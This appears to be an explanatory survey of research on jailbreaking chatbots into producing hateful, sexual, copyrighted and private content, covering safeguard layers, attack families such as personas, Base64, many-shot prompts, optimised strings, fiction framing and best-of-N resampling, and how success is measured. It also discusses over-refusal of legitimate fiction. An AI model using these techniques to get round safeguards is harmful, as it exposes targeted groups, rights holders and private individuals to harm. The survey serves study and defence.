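# Jailbreaking language models to produce hate speech, sexual content, copyrighted text and personal data

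## What counts as a jailbreak, and how chatbots are made to refuse

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies offer to the public through an app or a programming interface. These models can write many things their developers do not want them to, including hateful and sexual text, long passages from copyrighted works, and private details about real people. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce output its developer has tried to prevent.

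### From raw text to a chatbot

Building a chatbot starts with pretraining, in which the developer collects text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes this text as raw internet data, large in quantity and low in quality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two Claude models released that September lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The company removes duplicates and runs classifiers over the mix. Anthropic says the mix for another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, may also include users' feedback and bug reports, and data that users have explicitly allowed it to use for training.

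Some of this text is under copyright. Companies sued over it argue that competitive models need such material and that training on it is fair use, an exception in US copyright law (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*).

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to answer questions or refuse them. Because the web text it learned from includes slurs, pornography, song lyrics and phone numbers, a base model can produce those too.

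Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. NIST uses the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a small set of ideal replies. People then compare alternative replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Refusal training uses the same steps, but for certain requests the high-scoring reply is one that declines.

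Company policy settles which requests those are. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) barred:

- slurs and any language that demeans or dehumanises a protected group;
- erotica, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts;
- the lyrics of songs that are not in the public domain;
- private information about people, even where it is available somewhere online.

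Under these rules, forbidden text is still forbidden when it is written backwards, in cipher or in another language. The rules change over time. Two months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Rules also differ between companies, for instance on erotica.

### Where the safeguards sit

Refusal training works inside the model, and developers put further safeguards around it. Suppose a user asks for a pamphlet that demeans a religious minority. A company can stop the request at several points:

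1. An input filter, a separate program that reads the request before the model does, can block it. It may be a trained classifier or a set of hand-written rules.
2. The system prompt can steer the model away from answering. This is a block of instructions that the company running the app places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight.
3. Refusal training can lead the model to decline.
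4. A safeguard can act while the model is writing, by making some words less likely or by breaking off the reply.
5. An output filter can check the finished reply and withhold it.

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), sorts the published defences by these five places. NIST also covers measures taken long before the conversation and after it. A developer can remove toxic or sensitive text from the training data, and staff who monitor accounts can ban a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks.

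Companies combine these layers in different ways, even for the same model. The two Claude models in the September 2026 system card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights. Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is offered to vetted users. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations. What a chatbot refuses therefore depends on the whole product. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same point about the Model Spec's rules, which describe the model and leave monitoring and policy enforcement to other layers.

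Every layer has a known weakness. Refusal is a learned tendency, and OpenAI concedes that training can never cover all possible behaviours and that a model may generalise in unintended ways. The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as a single run of text, so the user's words can compete with the company's instructions. Filters are often language models themselves, and NIST warns that attackers can fool them too and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. The model also keeps the abilities it gained in pretraining, and refusal training only makes it unlikely to use them on request.

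### Defining a jailbreak

Researchers define "jailbreak" slightly differently, which affects what they count as one. Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who transforms a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. They count the attack as successful if the reply fulfils the intent of the original request. They don't judge the reply against the transformed prompt, because its wording may have changed so much that the intent no longer shows.

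*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) includes the refusal in its test for a jailbreak. If f is the model, x the plain request and x′ the altered one, a jailbreak has occurred when f(x′) is unsafe output and f(x) is not. This is the stricter version, and the better one for experiments, because a tester who never tries the plain request cannot tell whether the alteration had any effect. However, it treats the model's answer as fixed, whereas deployed chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. The same request may be refused on one try and answered on the next, so "would normally refuse" is a statement about frequency, and checking it takes repeated trials.

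NIST defines a jailbreak as a user's attack intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs, so a failed attempt still counts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) adds that the target is output the model is explicitly designed to refuse. This excludes requests that only change a setting. OpenAI, for example, lets users override its default rules but not its hard rules. Its rule against insulting people is a default, so a user who asks the chatbot to mock his appearance is not jailbreaking it.

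Four other things often pass for jailbreaks.

Jailbreaking is most often confused with prompt injection; the software developer Willison (2024) complained that people kept using that term when they meant jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a document. OpenAI gives the example of a blog comment that advertises a cryptocurrency and tells any language model reading it that the comment is not spam. The attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Usage is not quite settled, because NIST also calls it "direct" prompt injection when users write instructions that override the system prompt, and because a hidden instruction can itself contain a jailbreak.

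A model may also comply when a user asks plainly. Its safeguards then either failed or were never designed to cover that request, but the user did not bypass them.

Some models come without safeguards, such as base models and the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic keeps for testing. Forbidden output from such a model shows what the weights contain but reveals little about a deployed chatbot. Ahmed and colleagues make this point about earlier work that recovered whole books from a version of Llama 3.1 70B with openly available weights and no instruction training.

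Finally, an attacker can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. This requires access to the weights or to a company's fine-tuning service. It produces a different model, which may answer the plain request. NIST calls this attack "fine-tuning circumvention". Xu and colleagues exclude from their survey both fine-tuning and "pre-filling", in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. Excluding pre-filling is debatable, because where a company's interface lets users supply those words, they are an input like any other, and using them to defeat a refusal fits the definition of a jailbreak.

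### Composed and memorised content

Models produce the four kinds of forbidden output in two ways. A model usually composes a hateful post or an explicit story, in sentences that may never have existed before. A page of a novel or a stranger's phone number is memorised, meaning that the weights store text from the training data and the model reproduces it exactly or almost exactly. Getting a model to output memorised content is called extraction.

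The difference affects what counts as proof. To show that a chatbot wrote something hateful, one compares the reply with a rule, and reasonable people may disagree about the result. Proving extraction requires comparing the reply with the original. Ahmed and colleagues count only long stretches that match a book nearly word for word, because short matches could arise without memorisation. Personal data needs even more care, since a model can produce a number that looks right but belongs to nobody. NIST notes that models which reveal email addresses may attach them to the wrong person.

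The reason an output is harmful also depends on its type. A demeaning pamphlet is harmful whether or not someone has written it before. Copying a book chapter is harmful because someone owns the text, and leaking an address is harmful because someone lives there.

Defences also differ between content a model recalls and content it composes. A developer can in principle remove a particular book or phone number from the training data, and the model then can't recall it unless another copy remains. Removing hateful text doesn't prevent hate speech in the same way, because a model can compose it from ordinary words. NIST cautions that removing toxic text from the training data can also make a model worse at detecting harmful content.

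| Output | Usual origin | Who is harmed | What counts as success | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful text | Composed | The group or person it attacks | Text that demeans or dehumanises a protected group, without critical framing | Raters or a classifier compare the reply with a written rule |
| Sexual text | Composed | Real people it depicts without consent; users too young for it; for fiction about adults, perhaps nobody | Explicit text that the developer's rules exclude | Raters or a classifier, after a look at what the rules allow |
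| Copyrighted text | Memorised | The author or other rights holder | Long passages that match the work almost word for word | Comparison with the original |
| Personal data | Memorised | The person it identifies | A correct private detail, tied to the right person | Comparison with the training data or another reliable record |

Some outputs fit more than one category. A model that recites a real propaganda leaflet produces hateful text from memory, and an explicit scene from a recent novel can be both sexual and copyrighted. A model can also output text that it neither composed nor memorised, but received from the user or a search engine during the conversation.

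### Hard cases

Ahmed and colleagues asked four deployed models to continue the opening of a book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first refused and needed a jailbreak. Only the latter two cases meet the definition of a jailbreak, although all four models produced text from the book. The cases that needed no jailbreak are arguably worse for the rights holder, because anyone could obtain the text by accident.

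A novelist may ask a chatbot to write a bigoted character. OpenAI permits depictions of hateful content in critical, analytical or educational contexts, provided that the text does not endorse the hatred. That list does not include fiction, though the rule on erotica does mention artistic contexts. A scene in which a bigot speaks and the story treats him as one seems to fall within the spirit of the exception, and a chatbot that declines to write it is probably over-refusing, that is, declining something its developer's own rules allow. But role-play and fiction are also standard jailbreak techniques, and a novelist and a jailbreaker may open with the same request. OpenAI acknowledges that the model rarely has the user's full situation or intent to go on. The output is a better guide than the stated motive. If the character delivers a complete pamphlet, ready to post, it can be used as hate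 speech despite the fictional frame. OpenAI takes the same position on extremist recruitment material, which it forbids even under a disclaimer.

When a user asks a chatbot for their own phone number, repeating it reveals nothing new if it appeared earlier in the conversation. OpenAI's rules also let the model turn an uploaded alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. But if the model has to recall the number from its weights, it can't confirm that the user is the number's owner. The same rules reject a similar exemption for political persuasion because anyone could claim to be the person they want to manipulate, and that reasoning applies here too. Lying about one's identity to get past a refusal is a jailbreak. Even if the user is telling the truth, a correct answer is still extraction, and it shows that other people could extract the number too.

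OpenAI's privacy rule applies wherever the information comes from. The assistant may give out the phone number of a mayor's office but must withhold the mayor's personal mobile number, even if a website lists it. Tricking a chatbot into finding the mobile number by web search is therefore a jailbreak. It is not extraction, because the number need not be stored in the model's weights. Cleaning the training data would not prevent it, so the safeguard has to act on the search or the reply.

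## How jailbreak techniques work and how their success is measured

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why refusal training fails, and researchers still use them to classify jailbreaks. The first is that the goals a chatbot learns in training can conflict, and the second is that refusal training has gaps in what it covers.

### Two explanations

Training teaches a chatbot to continue text in a likely way, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, which Wei and colleagues call "competing objectives". Refusing such a prompt would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing a very unlikely continuation. For example, a prompt can tell the model to begin its reply with a phrase of eager agreement. The model follows this instruction because it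 looks harmless, and a refusal rarely follows such an opening in the web text the model learned from.

The team tested this on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4 answered 22% of them with the eager opening and 6% with a neutral greeting instead. A prompt that banned the usual wording of refusals worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the team reversed the rules. These controls are good evidence that pushing against refusal raised the success rates, because the paired prompts are similar in form and differ mainly in that respect.

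This gap in coverage is called "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers a huge range of languages, formats and codes, while refusal training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. A model may therefore understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues encoded their requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, because it mostly could not read Base64.

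That last result makes Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem, because each new ability also gives users a new way to phrase a forbidden request. They argue that safeguards need to be as capable as the model they protect, since a filter can't block requests written in a code it can't decipher.

Both explanations remain hypotheses. Companies keep their training data secret, so the evidence is indirect, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the causes as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) aimed to test mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model blocks individually. Combinations were also the strongest attacks in 2023. One had a 94% success rate on GPT-4, and an attacker who could pick the best of 28 attacks for each request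 succeeded on all 32 requests. But a combination usually exploits both weaknesses, so researchers cannot tell from its success which one mattered.

### Techniques that push against refusal

In a persona attack, the user gives the model a character to play, typically one with no restrictions, and detailed rules for playing it. The model then has to stay in character to follow its instructions. This suits hateful and sexual text, where much of the content is the character's voice, but is less suited to extracting memorised text, because a persona may stop the model from refusing but cannot make it reproduce a passage it has not memorised.

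Fixed personas have become less effective. A popular one worked on 97% of the 2023 requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4, but on none on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play. (Another role-play prompt succeeded on Claude 9% of the time, although the paper's text gives zero for all the role-play prompts.) *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested six fixed techniques, including a persona, ciphers and an encyclopaedia format, on two recent Claude models. Of the nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, 0.17% succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

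Attackers can use a second language model to tailor the prompt to each request, either by using persuasion or by revising the prompt after each refusal. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 jailbreaks and found two methods of this kind the most effective. Because the prompts are tailored, the methods are not limited to one type of output.

Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Language models tend to continue patterns, so the examples make the model more likely to comply too. The examples can also set a tone and format, which helps when the request is for a hateful post or an explicit story. When the request is for the text of a book or a phone number, they can only weaken the refusal. Used alone, the technique worked on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet,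 a 2024 model.

Optimised strings are runs of odd-looking text that a program adjusts piece by piece until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The best-known method, GCG, needs access to a model's weights, so attackers compute a string on an open model and hope that it also works on a closed one. These strings exploit both weaknesses, since they push the model towards an agreeable opening and are unlike anything in its refusal training. In principle they can be used to produce any of the four outputs, because they suppress refusals whatever the topic. Souly and colleagues found them effective on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, and suggest that developers may have trained the newer models against them.

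Gradual escalation starts with an acceptable request and moves towards the forbidden one over many turns. By the end, the model is continuing a text that includes its own earlier replies, so a refusal would be inconsistent with what it has already written. The technique suits explicit stories, which can develop scene by scene, and perhaps long copyrighted works, which an attacker has to extract in pieces anyway.

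There is less evidence than one might expect that building up slowly over a conversation helps an attack succeed. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran five conversations with each of three models. The attacking model jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in two conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each, but three of the four successes came on the first message. The sample is tiny, and the attacking model sometimes refused to attack, so Gemini may be less safe than it looked.

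### Techniques that leave the ground refusal training covers

Ciphers, odd spellings and less-used languages work best for short composed text, such as a slur or a demeaning post, whose meaning survives translation or decoding. An encoded reply can also get past an output filter that looks for ordinary words. These techniques work poorly for copyrighted prose, because a translated or garbled chapter no longer matches the original. Input unlike normal conversation can also expose memorised text. For example, an instruction to repeat one word endlessly has led a chatbot to recite training data.

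In fictional framing, the user asks for the forbidden content as part of a story. This has been more durable than codes, probably because fiction is common in training data and legitimate use. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Voices Across Registers*, embedded 290 harmful requests in prompts for scenes in the style of twelve genres of fan fiction. They compared these prompts with six earlier jailbreaks, most also based on fiction or style, on eight models, six of which were small and open.

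The mean attack success rate was 73% for the fan-fiction prompts and 28% for the earlier ones. The rates were 61% and 9% for sexual content, 78% and 22% for discrimination, and 79% and 33% for privacy. When the researchers lengthened the earlier prompts to match the length of the fan-fiction prompts, the fan-fiction prompts still succeeded about twice as often. The researchers think this suggests that refusal training covers some writing styles poorly, but they acknowledge that they can't see the training data.

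The rate rose from 26% to 56% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 53% to 57% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is within the margin of error. None of the judges compared replies with real people's records, so the privacy figure measures how often the models wrote invasive text and does not show that they released personal data from their weights.

Luo and colleagues also tried a four-message conversation. In the most effective genre, the first message alone had a success rate of 89%, and three follow-ups raised it to 92%. Three other multi-turn methods reached between 38% and 80%. However, the team ran them as fixed scripts, and at least one, Crescendo, normally adapts each message to the model's last reply.

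### Trying many times

Because a chatbot's replies vary at random, an attacker can simply ask again. Suppose one try succeeds with probability p. If the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 50% after 693, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. A model with this failure rate is therefore unlikely to fail for a casual user who tries a few times, but will probably fail against a program that repeats the request thousands of times.

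*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that sends the same request repeatedly, each time with small random changes to the spelling or capital letters, until a reply is harmful. Hughes, Price and colleagues tested it on 159 requests from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test set, leaving out its copyright questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. The attack got harmful replies to 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it reached 89% within 10,000 tries. Those models are now two years old and the figures are out of date, but the method suits all four types of output because an attacker needs only one success. Ahmed and colleagues later used it to get past refusals when extracting books from models.

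The simple formula wrongly assumes that p is the same for every request and every try. In the Sonnet test, 0.6% is just one of the 159 requests. If every request had p = 0.006, sending each one unchanged 500 times would succeed on about 95% of them. Hughes and colleagues did this and succeeded on fewer than 20%. Some requests succeed after a few tries while others still fail after many, and requests that are hard to jailbreak on one model tend to be hard on others too.

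When p varies between requests, putting the average into the formula overstates the attack's success rate over repeated tries. Suppose p is 0.02 for half the requests and 0 for the other half. The average is 0.01, for which the formula predicts success on more than 99.9% of requests after 1,000 tries at each. The true figure is 50%, because the attack never succeeds on the second half.

The chance that a try succeeds, p, also varies between tries at the same request. After 500 tries on each of three models, the success rate with random spelling changes was between 3.5 and 22 times the rate from resending the same words. Luck also matters, since a prompt that had worked once worked again only 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Outside the laboratory, an account ban can also reduce p to zero.

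Hughes and colleagues found that success rose along a regular curve:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law: every tenfold increase in tries shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

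*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) later fitted the same data and found that Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law at all, and notes that averaging over requests with different values of p is known to produce such curves. For a single request with a fixed p, the chance that all N attempts fail falls exponentially with N. The average over many requests falls more slowly because attempts on the easy ones succeed early, leaving the hard ones.

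One way to model this is to let p vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, with parameters α and β. The expected success rate is then

ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried this on new data, and it fitted badly even with an added group of requests at p = 0. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try, while a large share never succeeded in 100. Whether those have a p of exactly zero matters, because Hughes and colleagues suggested that enough tries might break any request. A hundred failures cannot settle it. A request with p = 0.01 fails a hundred times in a row in 37% of cases.

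### Deciding what counts as success

Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of an attacker's prompts that produce the forbidden behaviour. For n prompts x₁ to xₙ aimed at behaviour y,

ASR = (1/n) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f is the model under attack and c is a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Studies differ in what they count. The Italian study divides successes by attempts, whereas Hughes and colleagues count a request as broken if any one of 10,000 tries worked. A rate of 5% on the first measure can describe a weaker model than a rate of 50% on the second.

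The judge c matters even more. Human raters are slow and costly, so most studies use a program. Early programs often just searched the reply for the wording of a refusal and counted a success if they found none. Souly and colleagues showed how misleading this is when they tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Its inventors had reported 43% success on GPT-4, but the replies Souly and colleagues got were mostly empty or incoherent.

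Their own test, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests, including some for hateful and sexual content. A language model grades each reply on whether it refused (1 or 0), how specific it was and how convincing it was (both rescaled to run from 0 to 1):

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

The StrongREJECT grader scores replies from 0 to 1, giving 0 to refusals and to replies that comply but contain nothing useful. To check the grader, five people rated 1,361 replies on the same scale. Compared with their ratings, searching for refusal wording overstated jailbreak success by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT grader was off by 0.01.

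The gap is so large partly because jailbreaks can make a model less competent. Souly and colleagues gave jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model trained to answer everything, so that refusal could not explain any drop in quality. The prompts that best overcame refusal in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

This penalty has since shrunk. Zhu, Wang and colleagues ran 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using biology and other science questions in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Writing a demeaning post takes far less skill than answering a graduate-level science question, so the penalty probably never gave much protection against hateful text. StrongREJECT's scale is also an imperfect measure of such text, because a slur can do harm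 without being specific or convincing.

Model judges disagree with one another too. In the fan-fiction study, success rates ranged from about 53% to 69% depending on which of four judges scored the same replies. Luo and colleagues counted a reply as a success when at least two judges did. One member of their team then checked 200 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts, and confirmed 99 of the 100 counted as successes but found 48 successes among the 100 counted as failures. The reported success rate may therefore be too low.

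The Italian study was stricter and required four of five judges to agree. One of the five, Gemini 3.8 Flash, classified 20% of the disputed replies as harmful, while the others classified between 58% and 67% as harmful. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the length of the reply could move scores by up to 30% when the judge only searched for set phrases.

### Checking text that a model recalls

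HarmBench has 510 forbidden behaviours, 100 of which involve reproducing copyrighted text. For the rest, including hate speech and privacy, a trained classifier labels whether the model's reply carried out the request. Its labels matched human raters' judgements about 93% of the time. A clear attempt counts as a success even if it contains mistakes, such as code that does not run.

Mazeika and colleagues judged this too lenient for copyright. If a model writes a page in the manner of a novel, a reader cannot easily tell a failed attempt at copying from a legitimate imitation. So they compare the reply with the original:

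1. They cut the real text into overlapping chunks.
2. They turn each chunk into a short code with a method called MinHash, which gives similar chunks similar codes.
3. They do the same with the model's reply and look for matches.

MinHash detects copied passages even when they contain small differences, whereas an ordinary hash would change completely if the model altered one comma. The test cuts replies off at 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so it can show that a model copied a passage but not that it could reproduce a whole book.

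HarmBench's classifier has no records to check personal data against, so it could count a convincing but invented phone number as a success.

### Results by type of output

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports one of the few tests to cover all four outputs. Contreras used a tool from his firm, Aymara, which sells safety testing, to write 25 prompts for each of ten categories and to grade the replies. He tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025. He dropped 24 of the 250 prompts because the tool graded them inconsistently.

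| Category | Prompts kept | Mean share of safe replies | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and bias | 22 | 91.1% | 68.2–100% |
| Copyright and intellectual property | 22 | 76.6% | 27.3–100% |
| Sexually explicit content | 23 | 60.0% | 8.7–100% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 22 | 24.3% | 9.1–45.5% |

These figures reflect how models respond to simple requests more than how well jailbreaks work, because the published sample prompts are plain or lightly disguised requests. With 22 prompts, one reply changes a model's score by 4.5 points, and no two models differed significantly overall.

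The categories are also broader than their names suggest. The sexual-content policy banned all explicit text, including fiction that some companies allow. The privacy policy covered writing in a real person's voice without consent, which many developers may regard as satire, so the score of 24.3% does not mean that models leaked personal data three times in four. In the Italian study, by contrast, three newer Claude models resisted more than 94% of attack attempts in the privacy category and did equally well on intellectual property. But that study's categories are also broad, and its judges did not compare replies with original works or records.

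### Current models

The Italian study used 7,826 harmful requests and ran two kinds of attack on all three models. In the adaptive attack, an attacking model tried many versions of a prompt and kept those that drew promising replies. In the other, it rewrote the request once with a persuasive argument, without feedback from the target.

| Model | Search over many prompts | One persuasive rewrite | Both together |
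|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 8.2% |

The newest model did worst, and the category that includes hate speech was among its weakest. Part of the difference may come from the team's use of another attacking model for Fable 5.1. Still, persuasion and search succeeded far more often against all three models than fixed templates did against the two older ones.

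*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single techniques that work on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with the Italian result for Fable 5, because a model can resist every general-purpose technique the testers try and still comply when an attacker tailors the prompt to one request.

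Many current models reason before they answer, writing out intermediate steps that the user may not see. This could make jailbreaks harder or easier under either of Wei and colleagues' explanations. While reasoning, a model may detect a disguised request, but it may also generate a justification for complying.

The evidence on whether reasoning makes models harder to jailbreak is mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tested ordinary models and their reasoning versions with jailbreak prompts, and which version did better depended on the model and the set-up. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) found reasoning models, including GPT-5, especially vulnerable to attacks aimed at their reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports work in which skipping the reasoning step made a model safer, but also work in which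 safety instructions improved safety more when placed inside the reasoning than in the user's prompt. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the model has learned to reason about, and developers cannot assume that longer reasoning makes refusals more reliable.

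## Hateful content

The United Nations defines hate speech as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another part of their identity. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this definition to test how well filters recognise hate speech written by language models.

Hate speech is text that is hostile to people because of their identity. It differs from toxic text, which is rude enough to drive people out of a conversation but may not mention a group. A courteous essay arguing that a minority is biologically inferior is hate speech even though it isn't toxic. An insult is hate speech only when it attacks someone for their identity. An unpopular opinion concerns a policy, a belief or an institution, such as the view that there should be less immigration, whereas calling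 immigrants vermin attacks people.

Stereotypes can appear without open hostility. Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, reported that Israeli researchers had found popular chatbots more likely to associate Jewish people with privilege, dominance and hierarchy, and less likely to associate them with warmth. This kind of tendency shows up across many replies, none of which has to break a company's rules.

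*Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, sorts harmful text into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias, and one text can fall into several of these categories. The survey also distinguishes explicit abuse, such as a slur, from implicit hostility, which relies on sarcasm, euphemism or knowledge the reader already has.

### Laws and company rules

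German law makes it a crime to incite hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups, and to deny the Holocaust publicly in a way likely to disturb the peace. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hate speech, including Holocaust denial, with exceptions such as threats and incitement to imminent violence.

AI companies forbid much that US law allows. OpenAI, for example, has a rule against slurs and demeaning language. Its moderation filter has a separate definition of hate, which Shen and colleagues reproduce. The definition covers text that voices, encourages or spreads hatred of people for traits such as their race, religion, gender, disability or caste. Google's December 2024 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans "hatred or hate speech" without defining it, and separately bans bullying and insulting others. OpenAI lets users override its rule against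 insults, so the two companies distinguish insults from hate differently.

For some groups, the definition of hateful content is disputed. Many governments use the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition of antisemitism. One of its examples of antisemitism is the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour, but it also says that criticism of Israel similar to that levelled at other countries is not antisemitic. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) notes that some people find these statements contradictory, or regard the example as a political view. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) avoided the dispute by including only types of incident that both the IHRA definition and a rival, the Jerusalem Declaration,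 count as antisemitic. This makes its results easier to trust, but leaves out the cases for which a chatbot's rules are hardest to write.

### Quotation, history, satire and counter-speech

OpenAI's exception for critical and educational contexts covers a journalist who quotes a slur to report its use. Software often fails to distinguish such reporting from hate speech. When Patel and colleagues had eight open models judge 11,315 Twitter posts, the models labelled quotations, news-style reports and critical opinions as antisemitic. They also flagged a misspelling of "likes" because it resembled a slur. Software also makes the opposite error. Halevy and colleagues found that Perspective, a toxicity detector that Google is now shutting down, gave a low score to a report of an antisemitic incident, because a report can describe a hateful act without using hateful language.

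A chatbot that reproduces a hateful historical document, such as a Nazi leaflet, helps a student if it also explains the document's claims and purpose, but without that explanation the output is propaganda that anyone can print.

Satire is harder to judge because it often mocks bigots by speaking in their voice, and a reader has to recognise the target. As with a bigoted character in a novel, it helps to ask whether the passage would work as hate speech on its own.

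Some models in the HateBench experiment wrote counter-speech (replies that oppose hate), which tends to repeat the claims it rebuts. Others used heavy swearing to praise a group. A human rater can see that these texts are friendly, but they contain the words that detectors look for.

Researchers also generate hate speech to test or train detectors. The HateBench dataset contains 3,641 hateful texts, and Shen and colleagues suggest adding it to detectors' training data. Their purpose is legitimate, but the texts would do the same harm as any other hate speech if someone posted them, and a chatbot cannot check what a user will do with them. Control over who gets the data matters more here than how the request is worded. Becker, Jongen and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026), restrict access to their dataset.

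### Experiments with personas and jailbreaks

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), an early experiment, used the system prompt to give ChatGPT 90 personas and had it write about 123 subjects, including genders and races. Its replies scored up to six times as toxic as they did by default, depending on the persona and the group it was writing about. The toxicity scores do not measure what share of the replies was hate speech, and the model is long out of date.

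HateBench measured hate speech more directly. Shen and colleagues wrote six simple prompts, three negative and three positive or neutral, and applied each to 34 identity groups. They sent each resulting prompt to six models, three times in plain form and three times inside each of two known jailbreaks, which gave 11,016 replies. Two hate speech specialists labelled each reply as hateful, not hateful or a refusal, and a third settled disagreements.

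The models wrote hate speech in about 9% of attempts without a jailbreak (340 texts) and 45% of attempts with one (3,301 texts, from twice as many attempts). The 45% rate is high given that half the prompts did not ask for anything negative.

Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same design and added three newer models. The table gives the number of hateful texts among 1,836 replies from each model.

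| Model | Original study | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 7B | 551 | 857 |
| OPT 6.7B | 310 | 742 |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 1,253 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | not tested | 0 |

The zeros are more reliable than the high numbers. Becker and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, as the judge to label the replies, and it usually erred by labelling harmless text as hateful. When they checked 100 replies from each model by hand, they found that the judge had mislabelled 36 of OPT's replies but none from GPT-5-nano or gpt-oss-20b. Much of the apparent rise in OPT's hate speech may therefore come from the change of judge.

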